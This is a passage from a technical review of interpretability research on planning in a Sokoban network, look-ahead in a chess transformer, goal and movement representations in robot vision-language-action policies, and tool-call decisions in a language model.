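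Plan extension kernels then lengthen these fragments. Forward extension starts from a box. If the box is going to move right from one square, it will arrive at the next, so a kernel copies the "right" activity there. Backward extension starts from a target and works in reverse, since a push at one square needs an earlier push that brings the box there. Kernels that continue a route in a straight line have larger weights than those that turn a corner, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

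Targets and walls contribute negative values, which stop a route from running past the target or into a wall. The extension kernels pass on negative values just as they pass on positive ones, so a dead end weakens the steps that lead to it. This lets the network abandon a route and try another.

The researchers call the last part of the mechanism winner-takes-all. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another, so a small initial advantage grows until one direction remains. The long-term channels do not compete in this way, so they can store a later push that conflicts with an earlier one.

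### A box that goes right twice and then down

Suppose a box stands on square 1, with squares 2 and 3 to its right and a wall to the right of square 3. The target is directly below square 3. The agent is to the left of the box, and the row above is open. The agent needs to push the box right from squares 1 and 2, then down from square 3. In the finished plan, the "right" channel should be high at squares 1 and 2, and the "down" channel at square 3.

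A toy version with invented weights shows how this can happen. Let $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$ be the values of the "right" channel at the three squares, and $D_3$ the value of the "down" channel at square 3. The box adds 1 to $R_1$, the target adds 1 to $D_3$, and the wall adds −1 to $R_3$. Neighbouring steps support each other with a weight of 0.8 in a straight line and 0.5 around a corner. Each update then computes

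$$R_1 \leftarrow 1 + 0.8R_2$$
$$R_2 \leftarrow 0.8R_1 + 0.8R_3 + 0.5D_3$$
$$R_3 \leftarrow -1 + 0.8R_2$$
$$D_3 \leftarrow 1 + 0.5R_2$$

from the previous values, and limits the results to between −1 and 1.

| Value | Start | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ (right from square 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $R_2$ (right from square 2) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 1 |
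| $R_3$ (right from square 3) | −1 | −1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| $D_3$ (down from square 3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The middle step, $R_2$, starts at zero and rises because it gets support from both the box's end and the target's end of the route. At square 3, "down" has a value of 1 and "right" has a value of −0.2, so the route turns downward there.

If a wall replaces the target, $D_3$ receives −1 instead of 1. The first update gives $R_2$ = 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the second lowers $R_1$ to 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. $R_2$ settles at −1 and $R_1$ at 0.2. The dead end two squares away has removed most of the activity at the box's square, so a push in another direction could now have the highest activity there.

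The agent needs five moves to make the three pushes. After the second push it stands on square 2, to the left of the box, and must move up and then right before it can push the box down. This detour appears only in the agent channels, not in the box channels.

### Tests of the mechanism

The researchers tested the competition between directions on a level with two equally good routes, one starting down and the other starting right. Both routes were active at the start, and within two steps one had suppressed the other. When the researchers zeroed the kernels connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active.

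To test pruning, the researchers used a level in which the search backwards from the target runs into a wall. The unedited network abandoned that route and found the correct one. When they made the negative values at the wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall. They then made the same kind of edit in cases, taken from 512 levels, where a step of the plan had lost more than half its activity next to a negative value. The edit prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. Negative values in short-term channels also come from competition between directions, so pruning is probably only one of several reasons for a loss there.

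The mechanism also explains why the network usually chooses the shortest route. Routes grow by a few squares per tick, so a short one is usually complete first and suppresses the others. The strength of activity in the path channels doesn't encode a route's length. To check this, the researchers started the network with two partly finished routes of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer route, but it chose the shorter one when the longer had three squares left to fill and the shorter had two.

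The researchers also used their knowledge of the mechanism to fix a failure on boards much larger than those in training, where the activity faded before a route was complete. Multiplying the weights that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve a 40-by-40 version of a level it had previously solved only at 20 by 20. Larger factors sometimes made the plan chaotic.

Four more networks, trained independently, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most of them showed the same competition between directions. The researchers argue that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. The evidence that it searches is strong, but it is harder to say whether it has a goal of its own, because its preference for finishing levels is spread over the kernels that start, extend and prune routes.

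Some of the agent's behaviour remains unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first to save steps, and the researchers can't explain how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change the plan it chooses for no apparent reason. The 21 unlabelled channels also remain unexplained, though they seem to matter little.

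### What the convolutional grid contributes

The Sokoban plan is unusually easy to locate, partly because of the network's architecture. The hidden state has a position for every square of the board, and each kernel works the same way at every position, so a channel that represents "push right" at one square tends to represent it at all of them. On a ten-by-ten board, including the outer walls, the researchers had to label only 96 channels to interpret 9,600 activations. The network's design largely determined in advance where the plan for a given square would be stored, which isn't true of the spatial maps in the brain's cortex.

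Individual channels stand for individual directions, which the grid doesn't explain. The 32 activations at a square could encode the four directions in arbitrary mixtures, and a probe would read the directions just as well. One likely reason for the separate channels is that the recurrent layers, like an MLP block, apply a nonlinear function to each channel separately. The layers that first process the picture have no such function, and the researchers could interpret their weights only after combining them with those of the next layer. Even in the recurrent layers, 29 channels combine several directions, and the activity in some channels is a square or two away from the board square it refers to.

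The grid also shapes how the network plans. A three-by-three kernel can move information only one square per update, so the network has to build a route step by step. This is why it favours short routes. It is also another reason for having several channels per direction, since channels in different layers can extend a route several squares within one move. A network that connects distant squares directly might plan differently. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, which has no recurrent layers but is still convolutional.

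### A move two turns ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, uses a transformer that keeps the layout of the board, with one token for each of the 64 squares. An attention head can carry information between any two squares in a single layer. The full engine also searches through possible continuations, but *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the transformer alone, which assigns a probability to every legal move after one pass through its 15 layers.

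The experiments used about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solves and a smaller version of it does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White delivers checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as a move. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should influence its choice of the knight move.

For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that greatly affected Leela's output but hardly affected the smaller network's. They then patched the activations for one square at one layer from the altered board into the original. In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square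 and the first move's target square, the most influential lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. In later layers, patching the first move's target square had the largest effect.

One attention head, L12H12 (head 12 of layer 12), carries out part of this shift. It often moves information from the target square of the third move to the target square of the first. A single number, called an attention entry, sets how much information moves between them. Setting that number to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, so L12H12 can't be the only route.

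Given the first move's target square, a probe identified the third move's target square with 92% accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of Leela. The 92% figure applies only to difficult puzzles that Leela solves and that have a single best line.

Other parts of the look-ahead are spread more widely. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads, out of 360, whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. They blocked information from leaving the third move's target square through the heads for the piece that makes that move. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, which suggests that Leela uses these heads to compute which moves the piece could make from its new square.

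How much the head L12H12 matters depends on the kind of puzzle. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that it matters most when the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, as when a pawn captures the knight on g6. Such puzzles make up 83% of the original set. When the reply goes to a different square, no single head has a strong effect. In longer puzzles, L12H12 also seems to carry information back from the fifth move, and another head, L12H17, takes over part of its role when there is no checkmate in sight. Cruz also found weak signs of the seventh move.

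Cruz also tested positions with two roughly equal lines of play. Corrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. This suggests that Leela evaluates more than one continuation, although Cruz acknowledges that sophisticated pattern matching could produce similar results.

Leela can represent a good continuation without playing it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that Leela would choose at each layer and found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer has the right answer but the final output is wrong. The third move's target square and attention head L12H12 have much the same role in these puzzles as in the ones Leela solves. In 63.4% of them, the correct move still ranks first after the last attention step, so the final MLP block must cause the error.

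The moves that replace the correct ones tend to be quiet and safe, whereas the solutions often involve a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues therefore steered Leela at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering made it solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved. A network can thus plan one move and choose another, so locating the planned move through an intervention may not be enough to predict the chosen move.

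Later work suggests that the token layout in chess networks plays part of the role that the grid plays in Sokoban networks. *Chessformer* (2026) describes another chess network with one token per square. Some of its learned features are hard to interpret from the positions that activate them most, but make sense when researchers see which squares they are active on. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down a newer version of Leela into sparse features and found that information about a move gathers on the move's source and target squares over successive layers. One feature in layer 14 marks the target square of Leela's preferred move, and when active it is on the correct square 99.2% of the time.

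Within a square, though, Leela's individual neurons are harder to interpret than the Sokoban network's channels. Lin and colleagues asked three chess players to rate, from 1 to 5, how consistently individual neurons and sparse features responded to something recognisable. Neurons in the MLP blocks averaged 2.05, and the features that replaced those blocks averaged 4.15. The two networks differ in size, game and architecture, so this comparison can't show that convolution makes single channels interpretable. It does show that having a separate place for each square isn't enough to give each move its own neuron.

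## Goals and movements in robot policies built on language models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction giving the goal, and outputs numbers that drive the arm. Several VLAs seem to represent the goal and the movement partly separately, with the goal in the part that reads the instruction and the movement in the part that produces the output. But some of the main experiments intervene so close to the network's input or output that they provide less evidence than their headline figures suggest.

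### One pathway or two

Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which already relates pictures to text, and train it further to imitate recorded demonstrations. A movement of a single arm is typically described by seven numbers: three for change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper.

*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two designs. In one, a single transformer reads the images and the instruction, then writes the movement as tokens, much as a language model writes words. OpenVLA works this way, rounding each of the seven numbers that describe a movement to one of 256 values. In the other, a vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and a second transformer, called the action expert, produces the movement. The action expert in Physical Intelligence's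 π0.5 has 18 layers, each of which can attend to the matching layer of the vision-language model. It starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps into a chunk of 50 successive movements, a method known as flow matching.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) is the broadest study so far, covering five vision-language-action models (VLAs) and more than 420,000 runs, nearly all of them simulated.

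| Model | Parameters | What produces the movement |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 3 billion | A separate expert that attends to the vision-language part at every layer |
| SmolVLA | 450 million | A separate expert whose layers alternate between attending to the vision-language part and to the action tokens |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 billion | A separate 16-layer transformer, joined to the vision-language part by four connecting layers |
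| X-VLA | 0.9 billion | A 24-layer transformer that receives the output of a vision-language encoder |
| OpenVLA-OFT (OFT below) | 7 billion | The same transformer that reads the images and the instruction |

Most of the runs use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. π0.5 succeeds in about 90% of these runs. But Grant and colleagues cite a harder version of the benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, in which the objects start in slightly different places. There π0.5 succeeds in 8% to 38% of runs, depending on the suite. Perhaps π0.5 has learned to move to where the soup usually stands rather than to the soup itself. The two nearly always coincide in the training data, as the cheese and the top-right corner did for the maze network.

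### Replaying one task inside another

To test whether a policy's activations represent an object or its usual place, Grant and colleagues recorded them during a successful run of task A. They then gave the policy the scene and instruction for task B and overwrote its activations with the recorded ones at every time step. This method, called cross-task injection, applies activation patching over a whole episode. In π0.5, they replaced the output of the expert's last two layers at all 50 action positions. If those activations represent picking up a cup, the arm should go to wherever the cup is in the new scene, but if they represent a path, it should repeat the one from task A.

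The researchers scored the outcome by comparing directions of movement. Let $a_t$ be the injected policy's movement at step $t$, and $a_t^A$ and $a_t^B$ the movements in ordinary runs of the two tasks. Then

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t, a_t^A) - \cos(a_t, a_t^B)$$

where the cosine is 1 for two movements in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. A positive $\Delta_t$ means that the robot is moving more as it would in task A. The override rate is the share of cases with $\Delta_t$ above 0.05, after leaving out near-ties between −0.05 and 0.05. The tie-inclusive rate is the share with $\Delta_t$ above 0 among all cases.

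| Model | Override rate, ties left out | Override rate, ties included | Task B still completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| GR00T | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

Leaving out ties makes no difference for π0.5 but a large difference for X-VLA, where 60% of the steps are ties. The tie-inclusive rates for X-VLA and GR00T are based on gripper velocity, so they aren't strictly comparable with the rest. When X-VLA is measured on movement commands, as π0.5 is, its tie-inclusive rate is 39.5%. GR00T's headline rate averages very different results across suites, from 85.6% on the goal suite to 33.3% on the long tasks.

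The last column shows that injection almost always stops the robot from completing task B, which is a much weaker result than making it do task A. On π0.5, injecting a random vector of the same size also made the robot fail task B, but gave an override rate of 50%. If the chance rate is similar for the other models, an override rate of about 52% is hardly evidence of an override.

For SmolVLA, though, the 52.1% is the average of two experiments, one injecting into the expert (78.6%) and one injecting into the vision-language part (25.6%). Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way its two parts alternate. But their intervention was also weaker on this model. Because of how SmolVLA's software runs its layers, they replaced only what each MLP block added to the residual stream, not the whole stream as on the other models.

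### Why the rate on π0.5 is so high

The location of the injection nearly guarantees the 99.6% override rate, so the rate is weak evidence about what π0.5 has learned. The researchers overwrote the activations at the expert's last layer, after which only a final conversion into movements remains. Those activations no longer depend on the new scene, so the policy can do little except output the old movements. Grant and colleagues confirm this in an appendix. When they also reused the random noise from the recorded run, the output matched the recorded movement exactly. Similarly, patching the last layer of a language model always transfers the next token. A policy that normally located every object by sight would probably give much the same rate.

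The researchers also tried weaker injections, mixing the recorded activations with the live ones in different proportions and running 35 episodes for each proportion. When the mix was a quarter recorded, the robot's movement was closer to task A's in only 4 episodes, and it still completed task B in 19. When the mix was half recorded, its movement was closer to task A's in 34. The expert's output therefore shifts gradually over this range, and the recorded activations don't simply switch a complete movement on or off.

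A high override rate also doesn't mean that the robot performs task A. When the researchers injected the recorded steps in a random order, the rate fell only from 100% to 87%. On three other copies of π0.5, it fell to between 70% and 83%. Shuffled steps can't form an orderly attempt at a task, so the measure must partly reflect a general tendency to move in task A's direction. To compare whole paths, the researchers used dynamic time warping, which stretches one path in time to fit another before measuring the distance between them. In 87.0% of 338 episodes, the gripper's path was closer to task A's than to task B's. On the long tasks, the share fell to 45.8%, partly because injection often cut those runs short.

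### An arm that reaches for empty air

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a real UR10e robot arm, using a copy of π0.5 trained on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. Normally the arm succeeded in 76.2% of trials. They used two tasks for the injection: putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one.

When the block activations were injected under the toy instruction, the arm stacked the blocks in all 26 trials. When the toy activations were injected under the block instruction, it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 trials. In the other eight, it reached for the toy, failed to grasp it, and then did something else. The arm never did the wrong task without injection, and it did the wrong task once in 48 trials when a random vector of the same size was injected.

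The researchers then moved the object used in the recorded task by 10 to 15 centimetres and injected the activations again. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position and closed its gripper on nothing. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. The activations must therefore specify a place, or a movement to that place. If they had identified the object to grasp, and the expert had then located it, the arm should have gone to the object's new position.

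But this applies to the last two layers of the expert, where the injection left no later step that could locate the toy. Without injection, the same policy reached the displaced object. So the policy as a whole uses the image to find its target, and by the end of the expert it has computed a movement that no longer depends on the object. The experiment doesn't show that π0.5 normally stores fixed positions for each task, although Grant and colleagues interpret it that way and speak of coordinate-bound motor programs. They acknowledge that the positions might be relative to the scene rather than the workspace. To find out which, they would have to shift the whole simulated scene.

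Runs without any injection give better evidence that π0.5 relies on familiar positions. On one of the long LIBERO tasks, it failed from all 25 starting layouts in one set, but succeeded from 23 and 20 out of 25 in the two neighbouring sets. OFT succeeded from 23 of the 25 layouts where π0.5 failed, so the task can be done from most of them.

### What the policies do with the instruction

A robot may not need an instruction if it can infer its task from the scene. Grant and colleagues tested this by leaving the instruction empty. The scene usually suggests what to do in LIBERO's object suite, but all ten tasks in the goal suite share one scene.

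| Model | Object suite, correct instruction | Object suite, no instruction | Goal suite, correct instruction | Goal suite, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| GR00T | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |

SmolVLA is the exception, failing all 500 attempts at the object suite without an instruction. But when a copy of SmolVLA trained for MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark, was given no instruction, its success rate on the easy tasks fell only from 85% to 82%. How much a VLA relies on the instruction seems to depend as much on its training as on its design.

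π0.5 doesn't always follow the meaning of an instruction, even when it needs one. When told not to do a task, in an instruction that still named the action, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs. Replacing the object's name with another had no measurable effect on where the gripper ended up, in 220 runs of the object suite and 180 of the goal suite. But π0.5 must be using the instruction in the goal suite, because it completes the right task over 90% of the time and the scene doesn't show which task is the right one. Perhaps it recognises a familiar instruction as a whole and has no good response to an unfamiliar one.

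Grant and colleagues report that probes on the late layers of π0.5 identify the category of instruction with over 99% accuracy. This is an easy test, since the categories include an empty instruction and a negated one, which differ greatly in their wording. Still, the result clearly shows that a probe can read information in the model's activations that often makes no difference to the movement.

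### Where the goal and the movement are

The strongest evidence about the goal comes from restoring it after removing the instruction. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of the same length. Then, at the instruction's positions in one layer of the vision-language part, they added the average difference between activations under the real instruction and under the meaningless string. Adding the same direction at every position was enough for π0.5, but SmolVLA, GR00T and X-VLA needed a separate vector for each position. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot completed the chosen task.

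| Condition | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T | OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler only | 8% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 20% |
| Filler, with the edit for the chosen task | 75% | 52% | 56% | 93% | 27% |
| Filler, with the edit for another task | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Real instruction | 93% | 92% | 96% | 91% | 100% |

The edit works on all four models in which a distinct vision-language part processes the instruction. It fails on OFT, where one transformer does everything, as in language models that call tools. OFT may still represent the goal in a form that this edit doesn't reproduce, and the OFT figures come from only 30 runs.

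As with the injection, the location of the edit limits what it can show. On π0.5 it worked at layers 2 and 5, while a pilot at layers 9 and 13 found no effect. Layer 2 is close to the input, so an edit there is similar to restoring the instruction. Surprisingly, one direction can replace most of an instruction's effect. The edit was not tested against a competing instruction, and the goals it restored were ones the policy already pursued in the same scene.

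The evidence that the expert represents the movement differs by model. On SmolVLA, injecting into the expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while injecting into the vision-language part usually left it stalled. Probes of the expert also recovered 58% of what an ideal predictor could recover about the robot's physical state, compared with 13% for probes of the vision-language part. The evidence is most complete for SmolVLA, though the intervention was weaker on that model.

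On π0.5, a classifier identified the goal with 76.4% accuracy from the best layer of the vision-language part and 62.6% from the last layer of the expert. Grant and colleagues call this 14-point gap modest, and it compares one part's best layer with the other's last. The gap is 10 points between the two parts' best layers and about 6 between their last layers. The expert clearly contains information about the goal too.

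The researchers also tried to separate goals from movements within the expert. They took the 20 dimensions, out of 1,024 in its last layer, that best distinguished goals, and replaced their values with those from another task. The robot usually still completed its original task. It also did so when they swapped 15 dimensions related to movement, so the result may only mean that the policy tolerates small changes.

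In GR00T, removing any one of the 16 layers that produce movement reduced the success rate to zero, while removing one of the four connecting layers left it at 40% to 80%. This shows that each movement layer is necessary, but we would expect that regardless of what the layers represent.

Some separation is inevitable in these designs, because the instruction enters only through the vision-language part and the movement commands come out only through the expert. Engineers chose this division in advance, whereas neuroscientists have to discover any such division in the cortex by experiment. The evidence so far doesn't settle how much each part of a VLA contributes to turning a goal into a movement.

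### Single features

Grant and colleagues also looked for smaller units by training more than 520 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the five models. They picked out features that were more active in tasks involving a given concept, such as "open" or "bowl", and removed them one at a time. Removing a feature did not affect success in 28% of concept-task combinations on SmolVLA, 54% on π0.5, 59% on GR00T, 82% on X-VLA and 92% on OFT. They conclude that most concepts are spread redundantly over several features.

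But in two of the models, single features could also be critical. At most layers of π0.5's expert and of GR00T's movement transformer, removing one feature lowered the success rate by at least 50 percentage points in 40% or more of the combinations. At almost every layer of the other three models, fewer than 10% of the combinations had an effect this large.

If removing a feature stops a robot from completing a task, the feature might represent that task, or the robot might need it for any movement. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the second possibility. They found the points where the gripper's path changes course and grouped similar ones into recurring events, such as grasping or releasing, using camera images to help. They then ranked SAE features by how sharply each feature's activity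 rose, fell or spiked at those events, and removed the top few one at a time.

In OpenVLA's last layer, removing a feature matched to events lowered the average success rate from 68.0% to 48.8%. Removing features that were simply very active lowered it to about 64%, and removing random features had no effect. The timing of a feature's activity therefore helps identify which features affect success in this model.

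In π0.5's vision-language part, removing highly ranked features lowered success by at most 3 points, whichever ranking was used. In the expert, removing a single highly ranked feature reduced success from 96.4% to between 0% and 15%, depending on the layer, and removing features that were just highly active did as much damage as removing those matched to events. In both OpenVLA and π0.5's expert, removing a feature chosen for one task lowered success on another by nearly as much. These features are necessary but not selective, so they don't localise a particular action.

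The vision-language part was sometimes less robust. When Jin and colleagues removed 16 random features at once from its first layer, success in the goal suite fell from 97.8% to 8.0%. In the other suites it fell much less, to between 53% and 77%. At layer 16, the same intervention had almost no effect. This fits the other evidence that π0.5 reads the instruction early and needs it most in the goal suite. The effect also depends on the layer because each layer of the expert reads the matching layer of the vision-language part, so a late change reaches fewer of the expert's layers.

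Changing a feature's strength can be more useful than removing it. When the activity of one feature in the expert was increased by half, the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher on one task and completed all 30 trials. Changing a different feature added 7.2 centimetres on another task, also without a failure. The first feature came from the random sample rather than from matching features to events.

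### Speed, height and grip

A robot can lift a bowl higher without changing its goal. The earliest attempt to control a VLA's movements in this way used neurons that promote particular words. An active neuron in an MLP block adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, and researchers can check which tokens that vector makes more likely. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) collected groups of 10 or 20 neurons whose top tokens suggested "fast", "slow", "up" and so on, and held their activations at a fixed value while the policy ran.

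In simulation with OpenVLA, the "fast" neurons made the gripper travel about 28% further than the "slow" ones on average. Häon and colleagues also tested a UR5 arm controlled by π0-FAST, a VLA that outputs movements as tokens. They had trained it on demonstrations that varied in height and speed, with instructions that mentioned neither. The "low" neurons lowered the arm's path, and the "slow" neurons reduced its speed. The "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference, perhaps because the arm's usual movements were already high and fast. The speed test was less direct than the height test, because the researchers measured the steered commands without letting the arm carry them out.

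This result is unusual because the researchers chose the neurons only for their connection with words, yet some of them changed the movement. It suggests that training on robot data preserves some links between words for ways of moving and the movements themselves. Action tokens were among the top tokens of some neurons in every layer, though they were most common in the last layer. Words and movements therefore seem to mix throughout the network in these single-pathway models.

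The method has not worked reliably for other purposes. Jin and colleagues tried to make an arm approach red or yellow chips using vectors linked to the colour names, and found no consistent shift. Buurmeijer and colleagues used the method on a task where the robot should preferably grasp a wine bottle by its base. With the method, the robot did so in 3% of runs, compared with 28% without intervention.

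Their own method does better. They train a linear probe to predict some property of the behaviour, such as the height of a lift, from a layer's activations averaged over all tokens. If the prediction is outside the desired range, they add the smallest vector that brings it to the edge of the range,

$$u = (\xi^* - \hat{\xi}) \, \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

where $\hat{\xi}$ is the probe's prediction, $\xi^*$ the nearest acceptable value and $w$ the probe's weights. If the probe predicts a lift of 15 centimetres and the limit is 10, the vector lowers the prediction by exactly 5. If the prediction is already acceptable, nothing changes. Ordinary steering adds the same vector every time, whether or not the robot needs correcting.

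The formula guarantees only the probe's prediction, so Buurmeijer and colleagues tested the behaviour of π0.5 separately. With the intervention, the share of grasps at the base of the wine bottle rose from 28% to 73%. On a real arm, the share of grasps of a full coffee mug by its handle rose from 14% to 74%, compared with 46% when the request was put in the instruction instead. In two further tests, the robot had to pick a safe object, such as a banana rather than a metal fork to put in a blender. It chose correctly about half the time without the intervention and in all 50 trials of each test with it. In simulation, the method also kept the height of a lift within set limits much more often than rewording the instruction did.

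All of these interventions were in the vision-language part of π0.5. They affected both the goal, such as choosing a banana, and the movement, such as the height of a lift. The vision-language part therefore influences at least some details of how the arm moves, so the policy doesn't keep goals entirely in one part and movements entirely in the other. A researcher can control those details through a direction in the vision-language part, but it is uncertain whether the policy normally uses that direction.

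The probe results are harder to interpret. Across four VLAs, the probes explained 81% to 100% of the variance in the gripper's position but predicted its next movement much less well. But most of these models receive measurements of the arm's position as an input, so it is unsurprising that their activations encode it. OpenVLA receives only an image and the instruction, so it must infer the position from the image.

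### How much narrow training explains

Most VLAs in these studies had a final round of training, called fine-tuning, on a small set of tasks for the robot or benchmark used. In LIBERO, the objects start in nearly the same places each time, so a policy can succeed by learning where to move. We would therefore expect the failures with displaced objects, and they are weak evidence about VLAs that have seen the same objects in many arrangements.

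Some evidence from inside the networks supports this explanation. Buurmeijer and colleagues found that their movement probes were about a third less accurate on DROID, a large and varied collection of real robot data, than on LIBERO, while their position probes were equally accurate on both. One reason could be that a policy trained on LIBERO learns a rigid link between the robot's position and its next movement. They point out that real demonstrations are also noisier, which alone would lower the accuracy. Häon and colleagues compared π0-FAST before and after fine-tuning on DROID and found that the largest changes were in how strongly its neurons promoted particular action tokens, while their promotion of words changed much less. Fine-tuning therefore seems to alter the available movements more than the concepts the model learned from text.

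Grant and colleagues tested directly whether a shortage of demonstrations causes the dependence on coordinates. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 168, 512 or 1,693 demonstrations of the goal suite, and cross-task injection worked in 54 of 54 episodes at each size. They infer that a shortage isn't the cause. However, an injection into the last two layers should succeed whatever the policy has learned, so this result is little evidence for or against their inference. Ten times as many demonstrations with the objects in the same places also wouldn't add any variety.

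The same study compares the layers of OFT with those of the original OpenVLA. The two are nearly identical up to layer 15 and differ most at the last layer. The researchers take this to mean that fine-tuning forms the movement programs in the late layers. But both models were fine-tuned on LIBERO, one to output tokens and the other continuous numbers, so the difference reflects the type of output at least as much as the fine-tuning.

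Two of the experiments on real arms suggest that variety matters more than the number of tasks. The UR10e policy learned only seven tasks, yet without injection it reached for an object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been recorded. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on a single task, approaching chips of the colour named in the instruction, and varied the layout so that memorising a path wouldn't work. The policy's movements clearly depended on the named colour.

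To test this directly, researchers would train two copies of the same VLA on equal numbers of demonstrations, one with the objects in fixed places and the other with them scattered. Without injection, the second copy should follow a displaced object more often. Injecting into the last two layers should work equally well on both. To find where each copy stops using the image, researchers would have to inject at earlier and earlier layers of the expert until the arm began to reach for the object's new position.

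## How a language model decides whether to call a tool

A language model's decision to call a tool is easier to measure than a robot's movement, because in many models the first token of the response shows whether the model is calling one. In one such model, Qwen3-8B, adding or subtracting a single vector at one layer reverses the decision on every test prompt of a certain kind. But the computation behind that vector involves most of the model's components.

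### A decision in one token

A model that can call tools receives a long prompt, most of which is a scaffold the developer wrote. The scaffold contains instructions about the model's role, a schema for each tool (its name, purpose and inputs) and a template for tool calls. The user's request comes last. To call a tool, the model writes a special marker token, followed by the tool's name and inputs. Otherwise it replies in ordinary text.

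Qwen3 models can write out their reasoning before they respond. When this is switched off, every response that calls a tool starts with the marker, so the decision depends on whether the marker is the most probable first token. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) studies the separate question of which tool the model calls.

To trace the decision, researchers need pairs of nearly identical prompts with opposite outcomes. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that in programming tasks, changing a single verb is often enough to change the decision. When Qwen3-8B has a tool for writing files, it calls the tool if the user asks it to "write" a function and replies in text if the user asks it to "discuss" one. The researchers used five execution verbs (add, build, complete, save, write) and five analysis verbs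 (discuss, explore, inspect, review, study). They built 500 pairs, keeping only those in which the verb changed the decision, so the results describe clear-cut decisions. They set aside 200 of the pairs for testing.

The effect of a verb on whether the model calls a tool depends on which tool is available. With the file-writing tool, "review" led to a call in 4% of 100 requests, but with a tool for submitting reviews it did so in all of them. For "write", the rate was 100% with the file-writing tool and 34% with the review tool.

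### From the verb to a vector

Gong and colleagues patched activations from the execution prompt into the analysis prompt, one layer and position at a time. Patching the verb changed the decision in early layers. In later layers, the patch worked at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts its first token. At layer 24 of 36, patching the last position produced a call on all 200 test prompts. This result isn't trivial, because a third of the network still runs after that point.

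A probe at the last position could distinguish the two kinds of prompt as early as layer 1, but patching that position could determine the decision only at much later layers. Information about the verb reaches the position early, and the model takes many more layers to turn it into a decision.

The researchers then averaged the difference between execution and analysis activations at layer 24 over the other 300 pairs. Adding this vector, which they call the tool-call vector, produced a call on every analysis prompt in the test set. Subtracting it prevented the call on every execution prompt. They also measured the effect on the marker's logit, the raw score that the model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The average logit was 32.28 on execution prompts and 25.11 on analysis prompts. Adding the vector to analysis prompts raised it to 32.50, and subtracting the vector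 from execution prompts lowered it to 24.80. Sufficiency and necessity are these changes as fractions of the original gap:

$$\text{Suff} = \frac{z_{\text{analysis}+\mu} - z_{\text{analysis}}}{z_{\text{execution}} - z_{\text{analysis}}} = \frac{32.50 - 25.11}{32.28 - 25.11} = 1.03$$

$$\text{Nec} = \frac{z_{\text{execution}} - z_{\text{execution}-\mu}}{z_{\text{execution}} - z_{\text{analysis}}} = \frac{32.28 - 24.80}{32.28 - 25.11} = 1.04$$

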